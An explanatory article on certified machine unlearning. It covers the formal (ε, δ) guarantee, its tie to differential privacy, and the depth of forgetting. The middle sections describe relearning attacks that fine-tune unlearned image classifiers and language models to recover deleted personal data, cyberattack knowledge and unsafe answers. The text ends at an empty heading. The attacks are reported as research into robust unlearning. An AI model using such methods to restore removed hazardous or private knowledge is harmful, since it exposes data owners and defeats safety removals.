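# Certified Unlearning and Guarantees on the Depth of Forgetting

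## What certified unlearning promises

Machine unlearning removes the influence of some training examples from a trained machine-learning model. Certified unlearning also provides a proof that the resulting model is statistically close to one trained without those examples. Much of the demand comes from data-protection law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people have their personal data deleted, but leave it unclear what should happen to models already trained on that data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete both users' data and the models it had derived from that data. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, took the order as a hint that companies may be required to retrain their models.

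A model such as a neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are on the training examples. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and training changes the weights in many small steps in the direction opposite the gradient. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller or different dataset.

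Each training example changes a model's weights, and that change remains after the example is deleted from the database. Deletion may keep the example out of future models, but Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) remark in *Descent-to-Delete* that even this may fail if developers build those models on top of old ones. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) describe a linear regression in which example i has a 1 in position i, zeros everywhere else, and the target value i. If training starts from zero weights or penalises large ones, weight i ends up non-zero if example i was in the training data and exactly zero if it was not, so anyone who can read the weights can tell which examples were used. In larger models the trace is more spread out, but Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) note in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*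 that it can often still be found by membership inference attacks, which guess from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data.

The sure way to remove data's influence from a model is to train a new one from scratch on the retain set, which is all the training data except the forget set, the data to be removed. Researchers therefore measure other methods against retraining. But Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022) write in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* that training a modern deep-learning model can take several weeks and cost millions of dollars, and the company would have to retrain again for the next request. It would also have to keep all its raw training data, which privacy rules may restrict.

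The phrase "the retrained model" is slightly misleading. Training runs with different random starting weights and a different order of examples produce different models, so the standard is a probability distribution over models. A retrained model may also classify forgotten examples correctly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting two circles and a star from a training set of shapes. The retrained model still classifies the deleted circles correctly because many other circles remain, but it fails on the star because stars were rare. Retraining removes only the extra knowledge that came from the deleted examples. The paper proposes calling this "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. By these definitions, certified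 unlearning certifies untraining, which coincides with unlearning only if the forget set contains every training example of the concept.

Exact unlearning yields the same distribution of models as retraining, ideally with less computation. For some models this is easy. If the model is the average of n numbers, subtracting the deleted number's share and rescaling gives the average of the rest. For neural networks, the usual method is to split the data into shards, train a separate model on each, and retrain only the models whose shards contained deleted records. This sacrifices some accuracy, and Neel and colleagues object that the best-known sharding scheme guarantees only that retraining could have produced the resulting model, which is a weaker standard than matching the distribution.

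Approximate unlearning edits a model's existing weights so that they come close to what retraining would have produced, without having to match it exactly. Many approximate methods are heuristics. Gradient ascent, for instance, raises the loss on the forget set, but nobody can say in advance how far the result will be from a retrained model. Certified methods give a provable numerical bound on that difference.

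### The definition

Write D for the training set, F for the forget set and R for the retain set. A is the training algorithm, so A(D) is the original model and A(R) a retrained one. U is the unlearning algorithm, which takes the original model, the data and the forget set and returns the unlearned model U(A(D), D, F). The algorithm U performs (ε, δ)-certified unlearning if, for every D, every F and every set S of possible models, both of these hold:

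Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ S] + δ

Pr[A(R) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] + δ

Pr stands for probability over the random choices in training and unlearning, with the data held fixed. The set S can express any property a model might have, such as "weight number 7 is positive" or "the model labels this photograph a cat". Because the inequalities hold for every S, they cover all such properties.

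The number ε, zero or larger, limits the ratio between the two probabilities. One may be at most 1.11 times the other at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times at ε = 1, and 148 times at ε = 5. The number δ is an additive allowance, which Guo and colleagues describe as an upper bound on the probability that the ratio limit fails. It has to be very small because an algorithm that usually retrains properly, but returns the original model unchanged with probability δ, still satisfies both inequalities with ε = 0. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical, which is exact unlearning.

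The definition needs both inequalities. Suppose half of all retrained models had some property that unlearned models never had. The upper inequality could still hold at ε = 1, but the lower one would fail for any δ under one half. It should fail, because observing the property in a model would prove that the model came from retraining.

Unlearned weights can be very close to the retrained ones and still reveal a deleted example. Guo and colleagues show this with the regression described earlier, where retraining would set weight i to zero. If an algorithm only shrinks the weight to 0.001, that value still reveals that example i was in the training data. Certified methods therefore add random noise to the weights. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) first estimates the retrained weights with a known limit on the error, then adds noise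 in proportion to that limit.

The definition began with Cao and Yang, who coined "machine unlearning" in 2015 and required identical outputs, which only very structured models can achieve. In 2019, while working on k-means clustering, Ginart and colleagues compared probability distributions instead and proposed the approximate version of the definition. Guo and colleagues wrote down the pair of inequalities for deleting a single example, under the name "certified removal", and satisfied them for linear classifiers with a Newton step, a single correction to the weights. Neel and colleagues extended the idea to long sequences of additions and deletions. Sekhari and colleagues changed which model the unlearned one is compared with, and asked how many examples can be deleted before accuracy on new data suffers.

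### The definition as a test

The inequalities are easier to judge when framed as a guessing game. A fair coin toss decides whether an observer receives an unlearned model or a retrained one, and the observer must say which it is. The observer knows the data and both algorithms and has unlimited computing power. Any fixed strategy amounts to choosing a set S of models and answering "unlearned" whenever the model is in S.

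Let a be the chance that the observer is right about an unlearned model, and b the chance of being right about a retrained one. A retrained model lands in S with probability 1 − b, so the upper inequality gives a ≤ e^ε(1 − b) + δ. Applying the lower inequality to the models outside S gives b ≤ e^ε(1 − a) + δ. Add the two and rearrange, and the observer's overall success rate, (a + b)/2, is at most

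(e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε).

With δ near 0, this ceiling is e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which gives 52% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99% at ε = 5, compared with 50% for blind guessing. An ε of 5 therefore rules out almost nothing, although a real attacker may do much worse than the ceiling. Similar reasoning applies if the coin is not fair. Leaving δ aside, seeing the model can multiply the odds by no more than e^ε, so an observer who gave a deletion a 10% chance beforehand can reach at most 23% at ε = 1.

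A data owner is more likely to worry about whether somebody can tell that their record was among the deleted ones. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, turn this into a game. The adversary gets an unlearned model and examples from either the forget set or an equally large test set that was never used in training, and has to say which set they came from. The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often it gives a particular answer in the two cases, averaged over all ways of splitting the data. Without this averaging, an attack that always favors the same answer on certain examples would seem to succeed by luck. Against a retrained model, every adversary has an advantage of exactly zero. Under an (ε, δ) certificate, the advantage is at most 2(1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)). For negligible δ, this bound is 0.10 at ε = 0.1 and 0.92 at ε =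 1. Above ε ≈ 1.1 it exceeds one, the largest possible advantage, so it is no longer useful.

Some papers measure the distance between the distributions differently, often with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures indexed by a number α greater than 1. Under the conversion given in *The Unseen Threat* (2026), a Rényi bound of ε at order α implies (ε + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ)-unlearning for any δ between 0 and 1. For example, a bound of 0.5 at α = 20 becomes ε ≈ 1.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) keeps the observer's whole trade-off between false alarms and misses instead of reducing it to two numbers.

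### The link to differential privacy

The two inequalities come from differential privacy, the leading formal standard for training on sensitive data. A training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the inequalities hold between the models it produces on any two datasets that differ in one record. Certified unlearning instead requires them to hold between the models produced by unlearning and those produced by retraining.

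An (ε, δ)-differentially private training algorithm A already satisfies the unlearning definition for one record. The full dataset D and the dataset R without that record are neighbours, so A(D) is (ε, δ)-close to A(R). The unlearning algorithm can therefore return the model unchanged, because if training never memorised the record, there is nothing to remove.

The converse is false, because an algorithm can unlearn perfectly without being private. Guo and colleagues show this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which answers each query by looking up the most similar stored example. Deleting an example leaves the same classifier that would exist if the example had never been stored, so ε = 0 with almost no computation. But the classifier stores every record in full until it is deleted, so it provides almost no privacy. An unlearning algorithm is told which record to remove, so it doesn't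 have to hide every record in advance as a private algorithm does.

Sekhari and colleagues define "deletion capacity" as the largest number of examples that can be deleted before the expected error on new data passes a fixed limit. For convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, where every local minimum is a global minimum), a dataset of n examples and a model with d weights, methods that rely on differential privacy alone can delete on the order of n/√d examples. Their own algorithm, which uses the examples to be deleted, reaches n/d^(1/4). With 10,000 weights, the divisors are 100 and 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, later proved that the √d is unavoidable for any algorithm that stores nothing about the data besides the model.

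A guarantee that relies on privacy also weakens as the forget set grows. If k records are removed one at a time, each removal adds another factor of e^ε, so the total after k removals is kε. The allowance δ accumulates too, and because each new factor also multiplies the δ accumulated so far, the sum is δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), or δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). Huang and Canonne prove the same totals for unlearning algorithms that handle k requests in a row, provided the algorithms keep no extra data and leave the model unchanged when there is nothing to delete. If a training run has ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for a single record, the guarantee weakens to ε = 1 and δ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for ten records, and to ε = 5 and δ ≈ 0.0014 for fifty. The observer's ceiling rises from 52% for one record to 99% for fifty.

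An unlearning certificate in the form given above covers the entire forget set at once, a difference that Sarmasarkar and colleagues stress. Its ε can therefore be compared with the ε of a private training run only after this arithmetic.

### What the comparison is with, and what it covers

(ε, δ)-unlearning guarantees can differ between papers, partly because the papers use different reference models. The definition above uses plain retraining. Sekhari and colleagues instead train on the retain set and then run the unlearning procedure with an empty request, and Zhang, Dong and colleagues do the same for neural networks. They do this so that training can stay noiseless. The two distributions can overlap properly only if both contain noise, so if the reference is plain retraining, the noise must be added during training, which makes every model worse even if nobody ever requests a deletion.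 Sarmasarkar and colleagues use an even looser definition, which requires only that some reference algorithm exists that uses the retain set alone.

The looser versions allow algorithms that return useless models. For example, an algorithm that answers every request, empty or not, with random weights satisfies the empty-request definition with ε = 0. It fails the definition based on plain retraining, because random weights are easy to tell from trained ones. A certificate against plain retraining therefore also implies, for small ε and δ, that the unlearned model is about as good as a retrained one. The other versions guarantee only that the result hardly depends on the forgotten data, so accuracy needs a separate proof.

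Definitions also differ in what the observer can see. Mercuri and colleagues state the inequalities for a model's output on a given input, which covers someone who can only send the model a query. Guo and colleagues state them for the model itself, including its weights, and this version is the one that matters once an attacker can download the weights.

Neel and colleagues distinguish the model a company publishes from the state it keeps. In their basic scheme, the server stores noiseless weights and adds Gaussian noise to a copy before release. The certificate covers the noisy copy. The next deletion starts from the noiseless weights, which saves computation, but those weights may carry traces of earlier deleted records, and someone who breaks into the server gets them. Neel and colleagues call unlearning "perfect" if the guarantee extends to everything the algorithm saves. They achieve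 this with little penalty for strongly convex and smooth losses, but their techniques do not seem to achieve it for losses that are only convex. A breach could also expose stored training data. The method of Guo and colleagues needs the full training set for every removal, while Huang and Canonne consider only algorithms without such side information because of this risk.

The standard definition also does not protect against someone who saw the model both before and after a deletion. Suppose a firm publishes the mean salary of n employees, deletes one of them on request, and publishes the exact mean of the rest. The unlearning is perfect, with ε = δ = 0, but anyone who saw both means can compute that person's salary as n times the old mean minus (n − 1) times the new one. Neel and colleagues avoid the problem by randomising the published model each time, which makes the pair of releases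 (2ε, 2δ)-differentially private. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* extends the comparison to the full sequence of released models, so that an observer of all of them can hardly tell unlearning from repeated retraining. Even this guarantee would not protect the salary in the example, because retraining would produce the same two means.

### Relative and absolute depth

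All of this concerns the model as released. Someone who has the weights can also change them, and a small change may bring back knowledge that no longer shows in the model's answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of ways to keep knowledge out of models, call forgetting shallow when it shows only in the model's current state. They argue for also judging forgetting by how easily the model relearns. Recovery attacks measure this by fine-tuning the model or shifting its weights.

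Depth can be relative or absolute. Relative depth is how hard the forgotten data is to recover from the unlearned model compared with the retrained model. To measure it, one gives both models the same treatment, such as a hundred steps of fine-tuning on ten forgotten examples, and then compares their accuracy on the forget set. Absolute depth, which involves no second model, is an upper limit on the accuracy on the forgotten data that anyone can reach within a stated set of changes to the weights. This set typically contains every shift v of the weight vector w with Euclidean length at most η, the perturbation radius. A limit t at radius η means that the accuracy at w + v is at most t for every such v, so a lower t means deeper forgetting. Zhang and colleagues prove a probabilistic bound of this kind for weights with random noise around them.

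The two measures can disagree completely. In the example of the two deleted circles, a retrained model classifies the circles correctly. An unlearned model that behaves just like the retrained one therefore has full relative depth but no absolute depth, because its accuracy on the circles is high before any attack begins.

Neither measure appears in the certificate, whose two inequalities have no term for accuracy on the forget set, radius or fine-tuning. The inequalities do hold for every set S of models, including the set of models that regain 90% accuracy on the forget set after a hundred steps of fine-tuning, so a proof about relative depth can start from them. A proof about absolute depth can't, because the certificate only ties the unlearned model to its reference. If the reference model performs well on the forgotten data, or would after a small change in its weights, an unlearned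 model with a perfect certificate will do the same.

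## How shallow forgetting is detected and how common it is

Recovery attacks measure the depth of forgetting by how much accuracy on the forgotten data the attack restores. The amount recovered depends on how far the attack moves the weights, how long it trains and how many forgotten examples it has, and each of these can also serve as a measure of depth.

Measuring by distance comes closest to the definition of absolute depth. The attacker fine-tunes the model on forgotten examples and, whenever the weights move further than η from their starting point, moves them back to the nearest point within that radius. If accuracy reaches 80% this way at η = 0.4, no accuracy limit below 80% can hold at that radius.

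The depth of forgetting can be measured by how much of the forgotten data an attacker needs in order to recover the rest. Any model can learn a record by training on it, even if it never saw the record before, so researchers often fine-tune on one part of the forget set and measure accuracy on the rest to see whether a few forgotten records are enough to recover the others.

Training time is harder to define well. Earlier studies timed relearning in seconds, which reveals little about how the learning proceeds. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) instead define the relearning convergence delay as the sum of L(t) − L* over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where L(t) is the loss on the forget set after t steps of relearning and L* is the lowest loss that training on the forget set can reach. In practice, the sum stops after a fixed number of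 steps. The delay is small if the model relearns at once and large if its loss stays high for a long time.

Tran and Woo prove that

0 ≤ delay ≤ κ · (L(0) − L*).

The condition number κ is the largest curvature of the loss at the unlearned weights divided by the smallest. When κ is high, the loss forms a long, narrow valley. Its steep walls require gradient descent to take small steps, so progress along the bottom is slow. The theorem assumes a convex loss, relearning by plain gradient descent with a step size of one over the largest curvature, and a condition number that never rises during training. It gives only an upper bound on the work an attacker needs to do, while a defender needs a lower bound, which here is zero.

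A small example shows how wide the range is. Suppose the loss has two directions, with curvatures 100 and 1, so κ = 100. One step of gradient descent removes all the error along the steep direction but only 1% of the error along the shallow one. The delay is about 50 times the initial excess loss if the unlearned model's excess loss lies entirely along the shallow direction, but the model relearns everything in one step if it all lies along the steep direction. The theorem's ceiling is 100 times the initial excess in both cases.

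Because the delay includes the initial loss, a badly damaged model can also score well. In Tran and Woo's image-classification tests, the existing method SalUn had a high delay, but in one setting it classified only 57% of the retained training images correctly, against 93% for the retrained model. Their own method, which combines gradient ascent with shrinking the weights and adding noise, achieved high delays with much less damage. They did not get the same result in image generation. When they added the same ingredients to SalUn to stop the generator Stable Diffusion from producing nude images, the share of nude images fell from 0.50 to 0.25, which suggests more forgetting, but the delay also fell, from 530 to 507, meaning the generator relearned faster. Tran and Woo attribute this to Adam, the training algorithm they used there in place of plain gradient descent.

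### Recovery in image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues measured recovery by distance. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Four classes contained "unlearnable" images, which carry perturbations too faint to notice, and the other six were clean. A model trained on unlearnable images tends to learn the perturbations and then does badly on clean photographs. The experiment covered both blocking knowledge before training and removing it afterwards.

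Zhang and colleagues then removed one class at a time by three methods. Influence functions use the gradient and curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would have differed without the class, then shift the weights to match. Gradient ascent ran for five passes through the data. Fine-tuning continued training on the retain set alone for ten passes, so the model gradually forgot the missing class. The baseline was a model retrained from scratch. For the attacks, they chose classes that the models produced by influence functions, fine-tuning and retraining had all forgotten effectively while staying accurate on the other classes, so a test of current accuracy would have found little wrong.

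The attack fine-tuned each model on 10% of the class's clean training images (500 photographs) and capped the change in weights at η = 0.4 or η = 0.8. Spread evenly over 11 million weights, a shift of 0.4 changes each one by about 0.0001. This was enough to undo unlearning by influence functions and gradient ascent on the perturbed classes. Accuracy on new photographs of the class returned close to its level before unlearning and to that of a model trained on clean images. The accuracy of models unlearned by fine-tuning stayed close to that of the retrained model at η = 0.4 and fell below it at η = 0.8. Clean classes showed similar trends, and fine-tuning also resisted the attack when Zhang and colleagues removed classes 1 to 7 one by one.

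Forgetting by fine-tuning may last because the method takes many steps on a lot of retained data, which stabilises the remaining classes while the model loses the target class. Gradient ascent and influence functions make "negative" updates, which a little training on the class reverses. The perturbations also helped, with most of the perturbed classes harder to recover than the clean ones at η = 0.8.

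Fine-tuning did worse when the unlearning request covered only part of a class. In those tests, 90% of the target class was perturbed images and the rest were clean. Unlearning the perturbed images should also have removed what the model had learned about the clean originals they were made from, but in one class, fine-tuning at the higher learning rate raised accuracy on those originals from 86% to 89%. None of the three methods consistently reduced the success of membership inference attacks to the level of a retrained model, so resistance to a recovery attack doesn't imply privacy.

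A text experiment gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, on sentiment and toxicity tasks with perturbed text, and tried to make it unlearn three of them. They used gradient ascent, fine-tuning and negative preference optimisation (NPO), a variant of gradient ascent with a bounded loss. On one task, accuracy was 76% before unlearning and 66% in the retrained model, but about 80% after each of the three methods. Accuracy also rose on a second task. The third task seemed forgotten, but a modest change in the weights restored it.

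None of the methods in these experiments was certified. Influence functions are closely related to the Newton step used in certified removal, but here they were used without calibrated noise or a proven limit on their error. The experiments show that common heuristics can produce shallow forgetting, but they don't establish how deeply certified methods forget. Zhang and colleagues approach that question separately through theorems.

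### Relearning in language models

Most of the other evidence comes from large language models (LLMs), which developers rarely retrain to remove data. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on personal information. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and publicly released emails from the energy company Enron. They then used each method to unlearn 20% of the personal details in the emails, and asked the resulting models for those details, such as a named person's email address. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on 50 examples and asked again. The table shows some of the results.

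| Model | Details recalled when asked | Recalled after fine-tuning on 50 examples | Passes through the 50 examples | General question-answering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 60.6% | 3 | 27.4 |
| Retrained | 0.02% | 13.1% | 3 | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% | 10 | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% | 3 | 23.8 |
| DPO | 0.0% | 66.0% | 10 | 10.0 |
| RMU | 0.0% | 18.3% | 10 | 8.4 |

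DPO trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know", and RMU pushes the model's internal activations towards a random direction. For 15 of the 19 methods, recall rose by more than 50 percentage points after fine-tuning. That count slightly overstates the problem, because recall in the original model also rose by 46 points. The retrained model is a better baseline. Its recall reached 13%, perhaps because company email addresses follow a pattern, or because Llama's training data already included the public emails before Chen and colleagues trained it. With gradient ascent and NPO, recall ended more than 40 points higher than that.

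RMU came close to the retrained model even though the attack on it ran for more passes, but its question-answering score collapsed. To find out why most methods failed, Chen and colleagues compared each layer's activations before and after unlearning. NPO left them almost unchanged up to layer 24 of 28, which suggests that the earlier layers still process the personal details and only the last few suppress the answer. RMU changed the activations more strongly and in earlier layers. A modified version of RMU, which pulls activations back towards those of the base model from layer 20 onwards, kept the question-answering score at 27.7 and limited recall to 34%.

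Forgotten information can also return when the fine-tuning data doesn't seem to contain it. Earlier studies attributed such "benign relearning" to shared topics, for example when general facts about Harry Potter bring back an unlearned passage from the novels. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) that sentence structure matters more. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and unlearned ten of these authors from a version of Llama-2-7B. They tested whether the model could again give the ten authors' full names.

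Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned model on one of two datasets. The first contained other questions about the authors whose names the model was supposed to forget, such as where they were born. The second contained questions asking for different authors' full names, in the same format as the target questions. To measure similarity in wording, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, divided by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracted the result from one. The same-format questions scored 0.45 for similarity to the target questions, and the same-author questions scored 0.23. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the same-format questions brought the names back within a few updates, while fine-tuning on the same-author questions restored nothing, even though many of those questions contain the names.

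Training on same-format questions about other authors recovered the names because unlearning had mostly suppressed the sentence in which each name appears, and this training restored the sentence. Yoon and colleagues split each answer into its template ("The full name of the author is ...") and its keyword, the name. During unlearning, the loss rose faster on the template than on the name. When they paraphrased the forget questions into varied forms before unlearning, the two losses rose about equally, and after 50 unlearning steps, training on the same-format questions no longer recovered the names. The paraphrases also reduced the damage to the model's other knowledge.

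### Methods that resist relearning

Unlearning that disrupts a model broadly also seems to be easier to reverse. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They record a model's activations on the forget set and find the dominant components, which are the directions in which the activations vary most. Many different texts share these directions. Gradient ascent changes the model mainly along them, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change. Relearning reverses much less of the change along minor components, where the activations vary little.

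A simplified model, which treats training as linear, gives the fraction recovered along a direction after T steps as roughly

1 − exp(−c · σ² · T),

where σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction and c is a constant. When a dominant direction has recovered 95%, one with a hundredth of its variance has recovered only 3%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning acts mostly on the minor ones. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, which originally answered questions about cyberattacks with 58% accuracy. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%. A baseline method, which pushes certain layers' outputs away from their original values, cut accuracy to 27%, but relearning restored it to 56%. Adding an earlier technique by Sondej and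 Yang, which filters dominant components out of the gradient, held relearned accuracy to 37%. It also did less damage to general knowledge, with a test score of 65.0 instead of 61.8. Adding Xiao and colleagues' technique as well lowered relearned accuracy to 32%. On a biology dataset, the full combination ended at 26%, about what guessing among four options would give.

Most of this gain came from Sondej and Yang's technique. Without it, the new technique lowered relearned accuracy on the cyberattack questions only from 56% to 52%. The main measure, the rise in accuracy during relearning, also overstates the benefit of combining the two techniques. The rise shrank from 17 points to 6, but about half of that reduction came from higher accuracy before relearning, 26% instead of 20%.

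*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents JensUn, a method that trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea" and to keep its original outputs on the retain set. The loss for both goals is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the original model gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 0.001, the initial gradient has a size of 0.007, compared with 2.0 for the more common Kullback–Leibler loss. Training therefore starts with small updates and can run for a long time without ruining the model. After 400 unlearning steps, fine-tuning on other topics or on the retain set recovered little of the forgotten material. Little or none of the remaining forgotten material returned when Singh and colleagues gave the attacker part of the forget set or, in a separate test, stored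 the weights at lower precision, which can expose hidden knowledge.

They also made the test of forgetting stricter. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails on every one of up to 15 paraphrases of the question, with and without unrelated example questions in front. JensUn reached 0% on their dataset of obscure facts by this standard, while several other methods did much worse than when tested with a single question. JensUn's result is somewhat surprising because it also trains the model to refuse, and the refusals that DPO taught were among the easiest to reverse in Chen and colleagues' tests. Training a model to refuse doesn't by itself make forgetting shallow, and JensUn's gentler loss and longer training may account for the difference.

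### Why the order of training matters

The depth of forgetting also depends on how the model was trained before unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies "local" algorithms, such as gradient ascent and NPO, which use only gradients computed on the forget set and ignore the model's training history. Local algorithms are popular for language models because the compute they need doesn't grow with the retain set.

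The proof concerns a linear regression with more weights than it needs. One model trains on dataset A and then on B, and another trains on B and then on A. Each stage keeps the weights near those from the stage before, so the two models end up in different places. Both then unlearn the same k examples by gradient ascent with step size s. If the rows of X hold the examples and y their target values, each step adds (2s/k)Xᵀ(Xw − y) to the weights w. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels y, so the difference d between their weights follows

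d(t) = (I + (2s/k)XᵀX)ᵗ d(0).

Here I is the identity matrix. In the directions that the forget examples span, every step multiplies the difference by a factor greater than one. At 5% growth per step, the difference is about 11 times as large after 50 steps. The two models' predictions on new data also diverge exponentially, so eventually at most one of the two models can be close to any given retrained model.

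Retraining in the two orders may produce different models, so each order may need its own target. The definition of certified unlearning allows for separate targets because the order of the stages is part of the training algorithm A. But an unlearning algorithm that ignores the order can't determine which target to use.

Yu and colleagues found the same divergence in language models with between 1 and 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model in four stages, on general instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests, and varied only the position of the refusals. They then unlearned the refusals with three local algorithms. In some models, the effect on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. In almost every case, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last.

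Yu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on depth in a different sense from resistance to relearning. They taught Llama-3.2-3B two wordings of an unsafe answer and one refusal for each of 40 prompts, in six different orders, and then unlearned one of the unsafe wordings. The other wording also became unlikely in two of the six orders, which they call deep forgetting, but survived in the other four. The unlearning algorithm was identical each time, so tests on a model with one training history may not predict how the algorithm affects a model with a different history.

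This result does not apply to certified methods because they are not restricted to forget-set gradients. Many also use the retained data, and some prepare for deletions during the original training. Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude all such methods from their claim. However, these methods require access to data that the developers of a large language model may no longer have or may find too expensive to process.

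### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful recovery attack proves that forgetting is shallow, since anyone can repeat it, but a failed attack shows only that one method, with one dataset and one budget, recovered nothing. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adding examples to the prompt extracted only 0.2% of the personal details from the NPO model, while fine-tuning extracted 57%. RMU resisted the same fine-tuning, but when Xiao and colleagues attacked it with most of the forget set, accuracy on the cyberattack questions rose from 29% to 55%, close to the original 58%.

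Small choices in how a test is run can hide a recovery. Yoon and colleagues found that recovered accuracy fluctuates during fine-tuning and can be highest partway through, so an evaluation at the end may miss the peak. When they rechecked an earlier benchmark with equal numbers of steps and took the best score during training, fine-tuning on mock-Latin filler text recovered Harry Potter trivia about as well as fine-tuning on text about Harry Potter. They also found that LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, recovered forgotten content faster than training all the weights did.

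The same doubt applies to the best result in the image experiments. The fine-tuned classifiers may have lost the class, or gradient descent on 500 photographs may have missed a better shift of the weights within the same radius. Testing can't rule out a better shift, because the radius contains infinitely many shifts in 11 million dimensions. Each attack gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can recover, so establishing an upper bound requires a proof.

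## Removing data from convex models with a Newton step

The first certificates of this kind covered models with convex losses. A penalty on large weights gives such a loss a single lowest point, so researchers can work out mathematically where retraining would end. Deleting an example changes the loss slightly and moves its lowest point a short distance that depends on the loss's curvature.

The Hessian is a square table of this curvature, with one row and one column for each weight. Each entry is how fast the gradient for one weight changes as another weight changes. In a convex loss, no direction has negative curvature. If the curvature in every direction stays above some positive number, the loss is strongly convex.

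A Newton step multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian and subtracts the result from the weights. With a single weight, this means dividing the gradient by the curvature. Suppose a model is one number w, and its loss is half the sum of the squared distances from w to 1, 2 and 6. Training gives w = 3, the mean. Deleting the 6 leaves a gradient of (3 − 1) + (3 − 2) = 3 at w = 3 and a curvature of 2. The step subtracts 3/2 from w, giving 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

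The step is exact here because the curvature is the same for all weights, as in any least-squares regression. In logistic regression, which predicts the probability that an example belongs to one of two classes, the curvature changes with the weights. A single step then gives weights slightly different from the retrained ones, and a certified method has to bound this error and hide it.

### The residual and the noise that hides it

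Guo and colleagues train their model by minimising

Σ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖² + b·w.

The first term sums the losses on the n examples, where xᵢ is the feature vector of example i and yᵢ is its label. The second penalises large weights, with strength λ. The third is a linear term with a random vector b, which the developer draws once before training.

Leave b aside for a moment, and let g be the deleted example's contribution to the gradient at the trained weights w*, including its share of the penalty. The full gradient at w* is zero, so the gradient of the remaining loss there is −g. With H as the Hessian of the remaining loss, the Newton step gives

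w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹g.

At the exact minimum of the remaining loss, the gradient would be zero. The length of the gradient at w⁻, called the residual, therefore measures how far the step has missed. Guo and colleagues prove that

residual ≤ γ(n − 1)‖H⁻¹g‖² ≤ 4γG²/(λ²(n − 1)).

They assume that each feature vector has length at most 1, that the gradient of each example's loss has length at most G, and that the second derivative of ℓ changes at a rate of at most γ. The first inequality holds because the curvature can change by at most γ(n − 1) times the length of the step, and this change is multiplied by that length again. The second holds because g has length at most 2G and the penalty alone contributes curvature λ(n − 1), so the step has length at most 2G/(λ(n − 1)).

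For logistic regression, G = 1 and γ = 1/4, so the bound reduces to 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With 10,000 remaining examples, the bound is 1 at λ = 0.01 and 100 at λ = 0.001.

The loss contains the random term b because even a tiny residual can point in a direction that reveals the deleted example. For any weight vector w, let ∇L(w) be the gradient of the remaining loss without b. Retraining produces w only if b = −∇L(w), while unlearning with a residual vector u produces w only if b = u − ∇L(w). These two values of b differ by at most the residual bound, r. If b is almost equally likely to take either value, then retraining and unlearning are almost equally likely to produce w.

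Guo and colleagues' theorem gives two suitable distributions for b. If its density is proportional to exp(−(ε/r)‖b‖), the certificate holds with δ = 0, because moving b by a distance r changes the exponent by at most ε. If instead each entry of b is Gaussian with standard deviation cr/ε, the certificate holds with

δ = 1.5 · e^(−c²/2).

The Gaussian needs a δ because its density falls so fast far from the centre that the ratio eventually exceeds e^ε. For δ = 10⁻⁴, c is about 4.4. The proof also requires a bound r that doesn't depend on the draw of b.

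### The deletion budget

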